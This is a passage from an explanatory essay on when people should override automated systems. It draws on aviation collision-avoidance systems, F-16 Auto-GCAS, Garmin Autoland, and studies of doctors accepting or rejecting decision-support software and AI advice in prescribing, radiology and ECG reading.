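Many advisories also seem unnecessary. About two-thirds were instructions to level off, which TCAS often issues when two aircraft are correctly approaching altitudes 1,000 feet apart, because it projects their current paths without accounting for the planned level-off. A pilot who knows this may discount the advisory, much as doctors dismiss irrelevant drug warnings. This also helps explain why collisions are very rare despite poor compliance. Katz and colleagues put the current collision rate for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours, nearly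 a hundred times lower than in 1970, though better radar and air traffic control also contributed to the decline.

Issuing fewer needless advisories is a better remedy than having pilots judge each advisory for themselves. The pilots' association IFALPA warned, as FlightGlobal reported, that an aircraft pilots see at a safe distance may not be the one that triggered the advisory. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, bases its advisories on the probabilities of what each aircraft might do next and explicitly weighs safety against needless advisories.

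*AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on detecting runway conflicts, notes that TCAS does not issue resolution advisories near the ground, which limits its help when an aircraft strays onto a runway. A pilot following an instruction to descend at low altitude could hit the ground. Many aircraft also pass safely close to one another at airports, so nuisance alerts would be frequent at the point in the flight when an unnecessary manoeuvre is most dangerous. A 1993 software revision aimed to reduce nuisance alerts at low altitude.

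### Autopilots that fly the advisory

Airbus offers an autopilot that carries out the collision-avoidance advisory by itself. It starts the manoeuvre within three to five seconds, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, an aviation safety encyclopedia entry. It aims for a vertical speed slightly beyond the minimum required and returns towards the selected altitude once the danger has passed. The pilot can disconnect it at any time.

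With this function, the aircraft follows the advisory even if the pilot does nothing, which on other aircraft would amount to overriding it. Crews of the A350 and A380 left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories across more than 130,000 flights, according to Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*. If those flights averaged eight hours and advisories were as common as in Europe, the sample would have contained only about 160 advisories. The 91% figure also measures whether crews used the autopilot, not whether they avoided the other aircraft. Still, it is far above the compliance rates from the radar study, and the autopilot responds the same way each time. SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research programme, concluded that extending automatic responses to all aircraft would make responses more consistent.

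Adoption has been slow. The function is standard on new Airbus aircraft, but in September 2021 only about a third of the A320 family and A330 fleets were using it, even though many of the other aircraft only needed to have it activated.

### The F-16 and the last second

Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, often because the pilot was disoriented or had blacked out in a hard turn. The US Air Force had tried six warning systems, but Air Force Magazine quotes Amy Burns, a manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), as saying that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Pilots who had blacked out could not respond to a warning, and others found the warnings so early and annoying that they ignored them or switched them off.

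The laboratory responded with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. It compares the jet's position with a digital map of the terrain and constantly calculates the path the jet would follow if it pulled up now. When that path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

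To decide when the collision avoidance system should act, the engineers had pilots dive towards the ground at many angles. The pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The engineers set the system to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. These figures presumably refer to the time left to begin a recovery, because a jet in a steep dive needs more than a second to pull out.

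The gap between 1.5 and 0.8 seconds greatly reduces both false and missed overrides. A conscious pilot who was aware of the ground would already have pulled up, so if the jet is still diving, the pilot is almost certainly unaware of the danger or unable to respond. Because the system acts only after the pilot's last chance has passed, it avoids nearly all disagreements with a competent pilot and does not have to judge whether a low pass is wise.

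This approach works only if the machine can still succeed after the human no longer can. An F-16 can pull 5 g almost at once, but a loaded transport aircraft responds more slowly and may not be able to climb over a mountain. A late intervention also leaves little margin for errors in the map or the measured position.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the designers' requirements in order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, for example by putting the jet out of control. Second, it must not interfere with legitimate flying, such as low-level attacks and close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions. Preventing collisions ranks below avoiding interference because pilots had switched off earlier systems that interfered, which left those systems unable to prevent collisions.

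Pilots can override the automatic collision avoidance system by turning it off or by pulling harder than it does. The first pilot it saved added to its pull during the recovery and reached 7 g. Being able to pull harder lets a conscious pilot do more than the machine, which is what Rogers had wanted from Airbus.

A companion system for avoiding other fighters gives the pilot less control. It coordinates manoeuvres with the other jet by radio, and one of its nine manoeuvres locks the pilot's controls until the danger has passed. The designers probably wanted to avoid the Überlingen problem, since a coordinated escape fails if one pilot departs from it.

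In tests, Auto-GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about one in 560, which would still be excellent for a system that acts when the alternative is a crash. Later, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the instructor could only shout over the radio as the jet fell, until the system recovered it.

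AFRL reported that Auto-GCAS had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, most recently in July 2020. The Air Force had expected it to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service. AFRL built the system and has an interest in a high count, but these saves are easier to believe than most claims of averted accidents because the system acts only when a crash is otherwise nearly certain.

### Two conscious pilots and Autoland

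Garmin's Emergency Autoland lands a plane when the pilot has collapsed. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* reports that the two pilots, who were alone on board, put on their oxygen masks at once. Autoland had switched itself on because of the low pressure, and the pilots let it continue. It announced by radio that the pilot was incapacitated and landed them safely near Denver.

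The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, defended the decision. The aircraft was in cloud over mountains, ice was forming, and the crew did not know why the pressure had failed. They were ready to take over if anything went wrong. US rules also let the pilot in command depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires.

*He Says, She Says*, a debate in King Air magazine between the flight instructors Casey and Casey, presents both sides. Deanna Casey thought the decision was right, though not the only right one, and objected to armchair criticism of it. The crew's decision is also easier to defend because lack of oxygen impairs judgment, often without the person noticing, so pilots in that position have some reason to distrust their sense that they are fine.

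Joe Casey replied that the pilots did not need saving and should have flown the aircraft. In thousands of training exercises on sudden pressure loss, he had found that the best pilots took the controls first, while the worst pressed buttons, often the wrong ones. He worried that praise for the landing would teach others to do the same. This is one instructor's experience, but it fits Bainbridge's warning that manual skill fades without use.

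The stronger objection is that regulators certified Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than an airliner's automatic landing system because they assumed that the pilot was incapacitated, as The Air Current, an aviation news site, explained. Garmin has not said how much lower that standard is. It can be right to give Autoland authority when the pilot is incapacitated but not when healthy pilots can fly. Suppose Autoland crashed once in 100 uses. If the pilot were unconscious and the aircraft would otherwise almost certainly crash, Autoland would save 99 flights in 100. But if two healthy pilots would crash only once in 1,000 emergencies, relying on Autoland alone would make them ten times as likely to crash.

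The crew could disconnect Autoland, so they were not relying on it alone, but they had little of the information they needed to supervise it. The flight manual supplement does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and go around. A pilot who discovered this just above the runway would have to take over at the worst moment. The safest time to decide whether to take over was probably at altitude, once the masks were on and the aircraft was under control. Deanna Casey would probably have taken over too, and she expects future training to recommend doing so.

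The King Air's manual limits Autoland to emergencies resulting from incapacitation, and the FAA said it was looking into the flight. The Air Current noted that the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed if the landing had gone badly, whether or not they had enough information to supervise the system. Billings had objected to this kind of responsibility without full control.

Auto-GCAS treats the pilot as unable to respond if the jet is still diving when any alert pilot would have pulled up. Autoland relied on cabin pressure, a much weaker sign of incapacity because pilots can put on masks. Once it had started, the crew had to accept everything it did or cancel it altogether, so they could not choose the airport and keep the automatic flying. One of them said over the radio that they could speak only on the emergency frequency. Garmin had focused on keeping frightened passengers away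 from the controls and thought less about what a conscious pilot might want. If the crew could have taken back the radio and the choice of airport without giving up the autopilot, they might have had a better option than either side of the debate was defending.

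## Doctors who override accurate decision support

Doctors can dismiss the advice of most medical software with a click, or never open the software at all. In large studies they dismissed half or more of the warnings from prescribing software, and in experiments they have often rejected correct advice from AI.

Doctors are often right to dismiss a drug warning, because the warning usually comes from a crude rule that leaves out most of what they know about the patient. They are more likely to be wrong when they override a prediction from a tool with a better record than their own.

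### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists and sociologists were comparing experts with formulas long before hospitals had computers. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He made predictions by counting how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each prisoner's favour, while three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl knew of no earlier comparison when they wrote *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

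In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The studies compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the evidence in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule such as an equation or a table combines it. The statistical method did at least as well in every study, even though the clinicians often had extra information.

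An early comparison covered 343 adults with schizophrenia who received electroshock therapy. Psychiatric staff and a 30-item scale each predicted how well every patient would do. Across all patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Many of the 30 items were psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient, but the scale combined the evidence more accurately than the staff did.

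Grove and colleagues later searched for every comparison of this kind in health and human behaviour, and published their full analysis of 136 studies in 2000. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. "Clearly better" meant a difference of roughly 60% versus 50% correct. The clinicians' training and experience made little difference. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common, so they gave no basis for reserving a particular type of case for human judgment.

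Many of these studies were about parole, college grades or job training, which are very different from treating a sick patient in an emergency department. Grove and Meehl also counted ties in favour of the formula because it is usually cheaper. Lower cost is a good reason to use a formula, but a tie is no reason to stop a clinician from departing from it.

Clinicians often replied that clinical judgment and statistical prediction did not compete, because they used both. Grove and Meehl answered that the two methods often disagree about a particular person, and that "One cannot decide both to admit and to reject the applicant." Even if everyone agrees that both methods are useful, someone has to decide which to follow when they disagree.

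### The broken-leg argument

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose an equation predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction, because the injury will keep the professor at home and is too rare for anyone to have included it in the equation.

The argument is sound in principle, because no formula includes every relevant fact, but people think they see exceptions where there are none. Suppose a formula is correct on a yes-or-no question in 900 of 1,000 cases, and in 10 of its 100 errors the doctor knows a decisive fact that the formula omits. A doctor who overrides it only in those 10 cases raises accuracy to 91%. But if the doctor also overrides it in 50 other cases that merely seem unusual, the formula would have been right in about 45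 of them, and accuracy falls to about 87%. If both kinds of error do equal harm, overriding helps only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the doctor picks.

Clinicians seem to miss that target. In most of the 136 studies they had all the formula's information and more, so they had many chances to spot a decisive fact, but their predictions were rarely more accurate than the formula's. This evidence is indirect, because many of the clinicians were making their own predictions rather than correcting the formula's. Dawes, Faust and Meehl addressed correction directly in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), and concluded that clinicians who can depart from a formula find too many exceptions and introduce more errors than they correct.

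A weaker version of the argument is that statistics describe groups, while a doctor treats one unique patient. Grove and Meehl asked readers to imagine a physician who recommends an operation but won't say how often patients die from it, because this patient is unique. Nobody would accept that reason. Grove and Meehl did concede a real problem, since the same patient belongs to many groups with different rates and it is not obvious which one to use. Even so, uniqueness alone doesn't justify an override. As in the broken-leg case, a doctor needs a specific fact and some reason to think it changes the outcome.

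### Drug alerts

When a doctor enters a prescription, many systems check it against the patient's record. They show a warning if, for example, the patient has a recorded allergy, already takes a similar drug, or has kidneys too weak to clear the usual dose. The warning is a soft limit because the doctor can normally click past it, sometimes after giving a reason.

Nanji and colleagues studied 157,483 of these alerts, which came from about two million outpatient drug orders. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 82,889 of them, or 52.6%, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. The researchers judged 53% of a sample of the overrides appropriate. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, 92% of allergy alert overrides were appropriate, but only 12% of kidney alert overrides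 were.

Prescribers overrode 78% of the kidney alerts. If the sample was representative, they wrongly dismissed about two-thirds of all kidney alerts. A later study led by Nanji at a 793-bed teaching hospital found the same problem. Doctors there overrode 73.3% of alerts, Becker's Hospital Review reported. About 60% of all the overrides were appropriate, but only 2.2% of the overrides of kidney alerts were.

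The difference is probably that a doctor can check an allergy by asking the patient, and may learn that it was only an upset stomach or that the patient has since taken the drug without trouble. Weak kidneys often cause no symptoms, so asking the patient is less likely to reveal them. The kidney alert compares a lab value with a dose table, which a computer does reliably and a busy person easily forgets to do.

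A high override rate may not mean that doctors are careless. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of a Korean hospital's alerts from 2019 and 2020, checked 382 alerts against the patients' records and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts was probably higher. But doctors did not override 182 of the 382 alerts, and at least 154 of those must have been irrelevant, though a hospital that counted only overrides would have recorded them as successes.

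With alerts like these, a doctor sees about 13 irrelevant warnings for every relevant one. Dismissing every alert unread would be right 93% of the time and save considerable effort. Alert fatigue develops this way, even in doctors who are neither lazy nor distrustful of computers. The habit carries over to alerts that matter, such as kidney alerts, which look much like the others and appear in the same place.

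It is impossible to tell from override rates alone whether the alerts or the doctors' decisions were bad. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. For warnings that two drugs may interact, that share ranged from 0% to 95%. A hospital has to review individual cases, as these researchers did, to find out which of its alerts deserve attention. The next step is to switch off the worthless alerts and keep interruptions for the types that doctors are usually wrong to override. Making every alert harder to dismiss would also hinder doctors when they are right to override.

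### Predictions better than the doctor's own

Disagreement between a doctor and a machine is a different problem when the machine has the better record. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) trained a model to predict which emergency patients were having a heart attack, and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Doctors tested many patients the model rated low-risk, and those tests rarely helped. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had serious heart trouble or died.

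Two checks suggested that the doctors were making mistakes, rather than seeing something in the untested patients that the model had missed. The researchers followed what happened to those patients, and they used the fact that doctors test more people on some shifts than on others for no medical reason. The doctors seemed to consider too few factors and give too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain. However, they never saw the model's predictions, so the study shows that their judgment could be improved but doesn't show whether they would have rejected good advice.

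In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. They varied whether each radiologist saw only the image or also saw the AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. They judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test.

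The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their estimates towards the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI's predictions were very confident and fell when the predictions were uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were uncertain but made confident ones less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own, which the paper calls automation neglect. This alone would lose some of the AI's benefit, but it could not make anyone less accurate. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same image.

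For example, suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone reads the scan. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 70%, and the AI also reports 70%. If they relied on separate evidence, the radiologist should combine the two estimates and conclude about 84%. But if both were reacting to the same shadow, the AI's report adds almost nothing, and the estimate should stay near 70%. A radiologist who concludes 84% anyway is too confident, and may treat a patient who needed only a second scan.

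The radiologists in this experiment were willing to use the AI, but they did not know how its evidence related to their own, and nobody had given them a way to find out. Their false overrides therefore had little to do with stubbornness.

### Trials with language models

Language models let researchers run similar tests on almost any medical question. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The comparison somewhat favored the model, because the researchers wrote its prompts while the doctors wrote their own without training. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

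Some later results are better. In a trial summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, 92 doctors decided how to manage five complex cases, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with ordinary resources alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. Even so, when a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer only 64% of the time, and the other 36% were false overrides.

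That experiment also offers a clue about what persuades doctors. The model cited sources, and the physicians judged whether each source supported its answer.

| | Adopted correct advice | Resisted incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| No supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| Supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

Physicians were much more willing to accept an answer when a citation seemed to support it, whether the answer was right or wrong. This may be partly because physicians who already liked an answer were readier to find support for it in the sources. There is little sign that citations helped physicians tell good advice from bad. With citations, they overrode fewer correct answers but accepted more wrong ones, and this second error is the subject of research on automation bias in mammography and ECG reading.

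Another trial found that AI did not improve accuracy more than conventional search tools did. Kremer and colleagues gave 82 physicians at seven hospitals complex rheumatology cases and let them use either a certified AI system or conventional search tools. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), the share of correct first diagnoses rose from 22% to 33% with the AI and from 23% to 35% with conventional tools. Physicians took 94 seconds per case with the AI and 206 with conventional tools. Without knowing how often the AI itself was right, we cannot tell whether these doctors rejected good advice or received little of it.

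### Advice in a working clinic

The doctors in these experiments worked from written cases, with no patients waiting. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of such a tool in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without the tool, and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days.

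The tool automatically used GPT-4o to read the notes as the officer typed them. It showed a red alert when it classified something in the record as wrong or harmful. The officer could accept, change or ignore the advice.

A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the outputs that came with red alerts and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed 19.5% of the 1,000, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from officers who had fully or partly followed it. The typical failure was probably to accept some of the advice and skip the rest, which a hospital would miss if it recorded only whether its staff clicked "accept" or "reject".

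Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the AI but was uncertain, ranging from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Treatment rarely fails within two weeks in primary care whatever the clinician does, so even perfect advice could not have prevented many failures, though the benefit might have been clearer if officers had followed the advice more often. The trial found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group.

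*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same clinic network, suggests that good alerts can change how clinicians work. The share of visits in which the AI group's first draft would have triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study. The researchers think the clinicians learned to avoid the errors. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts, though reviewers did find fewer clinical errors in the AI group. If the improvement was real, it is the opposite of alert fatigue, because clinicians who make fewer errors have fewer disagreements with the software to resolve.

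Advice also has no effect if doctors never look at it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a four-week study of 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department. Doctors in one unit could use SHAKED, a system built from several language models. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% of opportunities over the study. The odds of use also fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of using the system would have about a 20% chance four hours later.

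These doctors stopped consulting SHAKED, probably because they did not have time to open another program. They were not disagreeing with its advice. Parasuraman and Riley would call this disuse, but they usually attributed disuse to false alarms, and SHAKED seems to have made few errors. The doctors still used it more for radiology decisions, where it may have been worth the effort. Patients in both units stayed an average of 4.9 hours. The Kenyan tool avoided this problem by appearing automatically, but it risked becoming another interruption.

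### When a pair beats the better partner

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with an AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Hospitals usually keep a doctor in charge of an AI because they assume the two together will do better than either alone, which was not the case on average in these experiments.

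People working with an AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision, such as diagnosis, while creative tasks, such as writing text, showed more promise.

Choosing the right answer in a disagreement may take much the same skill as finding it in the first place. A radiologist who is better than the program can see that it has marked a rib as a tumour, but one who is worse has less to go on and will usually be wrong to override it. The experiments pooled by Berger and colleagues are consistent with this, since people who saw the AI's advice made more errors than the AI would have made alone.

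As models improve, fewer doctors will be more accurate than the model they work with. OpenAI's o3, which is no longer a leading model, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, according to epocrates. Internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. The cases were written up after someone had examined the patient and chosen what to record. The comparison therefore leaves out a large part of a doctor's work, but the model does not do that part.

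Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing cases between the AI and radiologists. Software would use the AI's prediction to send each patient either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the prediction. They calculated that this was best for most patients, and that few should go to a radiologist with AI assistance. The radiologist would have full authority over some cases and none over others, so there would be no overrides in either group.

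The proposal removes the errors that come from combining opinions badly, but it also removes any check on an AI that is confidently wrong. A hospital could reduce that danger by having radiologists reread a random sample of the AI's cases. Agarwal and colleagues also found that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more patients should go to a radiologist with AI help, so training might change who should read which cases. That training may not be easy, since experience made little difference in the older studies.

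### The doctors' case

Doctors have good reasons to want the final decision. The best supported is that they have information the machine lacks. In the radiology experiment, giving radiologists the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory results improved their accuracy, while the AI had been trained only on images. This advantage may not last, because a hospital can give the same records to a newer model. Doctors will keep their advantage longer with information nobody writes down, such as how ill a patient looks or whether the patient is likely to take the pills.

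Patients' preferences give doctors another reason to depart from a recommendation. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a doctor should act as if a disease is present when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. Suppose an AI estimates a 20% chance of cancer, or odds of one to four. If a patient thinks a missed cancer would be nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, the doctor should order the biopsy, because the odds are above one to nine. If a frail patient who dreads the procedure thinks a missed cancer would be only twice as bad, the doctor should not order it, because the odds are below one to two.

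The doctor in the second case accepts the AI's prediction but rejects a recommendation to do a biopsy. A hospital would record this as an override, even though the AI wasn't wrong about anything it had measured. Software that reports a probability and leaves the choice open would avoid many such disputes. It wouldn't help a doctor who thinks the probability is 5% because the patient "doesn't seem the type".

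Doctors also worry about cost and needless testing. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave 20 language models 200 clinical notes and compared their plans with the physicians'. The models' plans cost an average of $314 per visit, against $97 for the physicians'. Physicians had ordered no tests in about two-thirds of the cases, and the models added tests in 45% to 79% of those. Telling the models to be careful with money reduced the excess but did not eliminate it.

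A needless test can harm the patient as well as waste money, because a false positive can lead to a risky procedure. A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to run a standard panel of blood tests on a healthy patient may well be right. However, the study used the physicians' plans as its baseline, and physicians also make mistakes. Nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed guidelines and included something the physician had left out. Mullainathan and Obermeyer likewise found that doctors ordered too many tests for some patients and too few for others.

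AI diagnosis does not always cost more, either. Physicians Practice (2026) describes an article by the health-policy scholar Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, who argue that AI is overtaking doctors in diagnosis, choice of tests and treatment. They cite a Microsoft system that was tested on 56 complex cases and made the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, at $2,396 per case instead of $2,963. The physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, unlike in normal practice. One of the co-authors, Vinod Khosla, is a technology investor. But the system had a budget for tests, so the result suggests that over-testing depends on what designers ask a system to do.

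A hospital can measure whether a particular doctor's overrides improve decisions. Grove and Meehl recommended that clinics keep a tally of how their predictions turn out, and said that a trainee or a supervised clerk could do it. A hospital could ask doctors to record why they rejected a tool's advice, then check a few hundred cases later to see whether the doctor's decision or the tool's advice was right. It might find that "the patient has taken this drug before" is nearly always a good reason and "clinical judgment" seldom is. The tally would be hardest to keep when a doctor declined to order a test, because nobody learns what the test would have shown unless the patient later falls ill.

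## Automation bias in mammography and ECG reading

Doctors who reject much of the software's correct advice also accept some that is wrong. They fail to override it in two ways. In an error of commission, the doctor acts on a wrong prompt, for example by ordering a biopsy of harmless tissue because the software marked it. In an error of omission, the doctor misses a tumour because the software did not mark it.

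Hospital records do not reliably show how often machine errors mislead doctors, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone. To measure automation bias, researchers therefore choose cases with a known diagnosis, show readers a deliberately wrong machine output, and compare their results with those of readers who saw a correct output or none.

### Prompts on mammograms

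In breast screening, a reader examines mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Early computer-aided detection software marked areas that might be cancer. One product, R2 ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers but averaged two marks per case, so most of its marks were false alarms. When 50 British readers examined 180 cases with and without it, the marks made no significant difference to their average accuracy.

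*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what readers did when computer-aided detection (CAD) software missed a cancer. Of the 60 cases in the study, 30 were cancers. The software had left nine of these unmarked and had marked only the wrong places on another 11. Twenty readers who saw the software's output did so badly that the researchers asked 19 others to read the same cases without it.

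| Share of correct decisions | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases without marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers with the software still caught only 33% of the unmarked cancers, while readers without it caught 54%. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with the software recalled fewer women in every category, even when the marks were correct. That group may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, which could explain part of the difference, but the gap was much larger for unmarked cancers than for correctly marked ones.

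The readers had some reason to feel reassured when the software marked nothing on a film. All of them had taken part in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained only one or two cancers that the software had not marked. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers. Few readers seem to have noticed the change. Only ten returned a questionnaire afterwards, but four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its prompts had become more useful.

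In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the original trial to see whether its average hid opposite effects. They rated each cancer by how many readers missed it without the software, and each reader by how well they told cancers from normal cases without it. The software's prompts raised the chance of a correct recall by 1.6 percentage points when the 44 weaker readers looked at the 45 easier cancers, but lowered it by 14.5 points when the six best readers looked at the 15 harder ones. Across all the readings in each group, this amounts to roughly 32 correct recalls gained and 13 lost.

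The best readers probably lost more because weaker readers would have missed many of the hard cancers anyway. But the result is based on six people, and the researchers set the cutoffs between groups after seeing the data. Readers picked for an excellent first performance also tend to do a little worse the next time, although Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little effect here.

HealthDay (2015) reported a study in which radiologists in ordinary practice were no better at detecting cancer with software of this generation. The study compared about 496,000 screening mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it.

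### Wrong suggestions from AI

Later systems can suggest how suspicious a whole mammogram is, on a standard scale called BI-RADS. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when the suggestion is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

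| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm, because they combine the damage from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. The 30% error rate was also far above that of systems in clinical use, and it is hard to say which way this biases the result. Radiologists who often see errors may grow suspicious, so those who rarely see them could be even more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

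*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids the first problem because its nine readers also read the scans without AI. They were looking for brain aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm on the same scans, they gave that rating in only 7 of 30. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

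Experience seems to protect readers from false marks better than from missing ones. An expert can look at a marked spot and see that it is harmless, but when a mark is missing, the expert has nothing to check. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 screening cases with and without AI. For the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The test was small and had an unusually high share of errors, but it suggests that the problem Alberdi and colleagues found in older software persists.

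### Computer-read ECGs

ECG machines have printed diagnoses for decades. In 2003, Tsai and colleagues gave internal medicine residents two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with the computer's interpretation and one without, and swapped the sets between groups. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results. When the computer was right, residents read 68% of the ECGs correctly with its interpretation and 53% without it. When it was wrong, they read 48% correctly with its interpretation and 57% without it.

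The residents would therefore have misread 43% of the second group of ECGs on their own, and the wrong printout added only nine percentage points to their error rate. A correct printout improved accuracy by more than a wrong one reduced it, so by these figures the computer raises average accuracy if it is right more than about 38% of the time. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* checked the ECGs of 526 patients and found errors in more than a third of the automatic interpretations. A computer with that error rate would still help on average, if the errors were of similar kinds.

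Computer advice that improves care on average can still lead to the wrong treatment for some patients. Lindow and colleagues studied atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and the related atrial flutter. Doctors treat both with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. Over six months in 2016, computers at 31 Swedish health centres reported one of these rhythms in 988 patients, and 89 of the reports were wrong. The researchers found the doctor's own interpretation in 77 of those cases. The doctor had accepted the error in 36 of them, and 12 patients started anticoagulants they did not need.

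None of the 12 had a major bleed, but this is weak evidence of safety. At the expected rate of three or four major bleeds per 100 patients a year, a group that small would average one every two or three years. Some of the 36 doctors would probably have misread the rhythm without the computer too, since several of the tracings were difficult. In an earlier hospital study described in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

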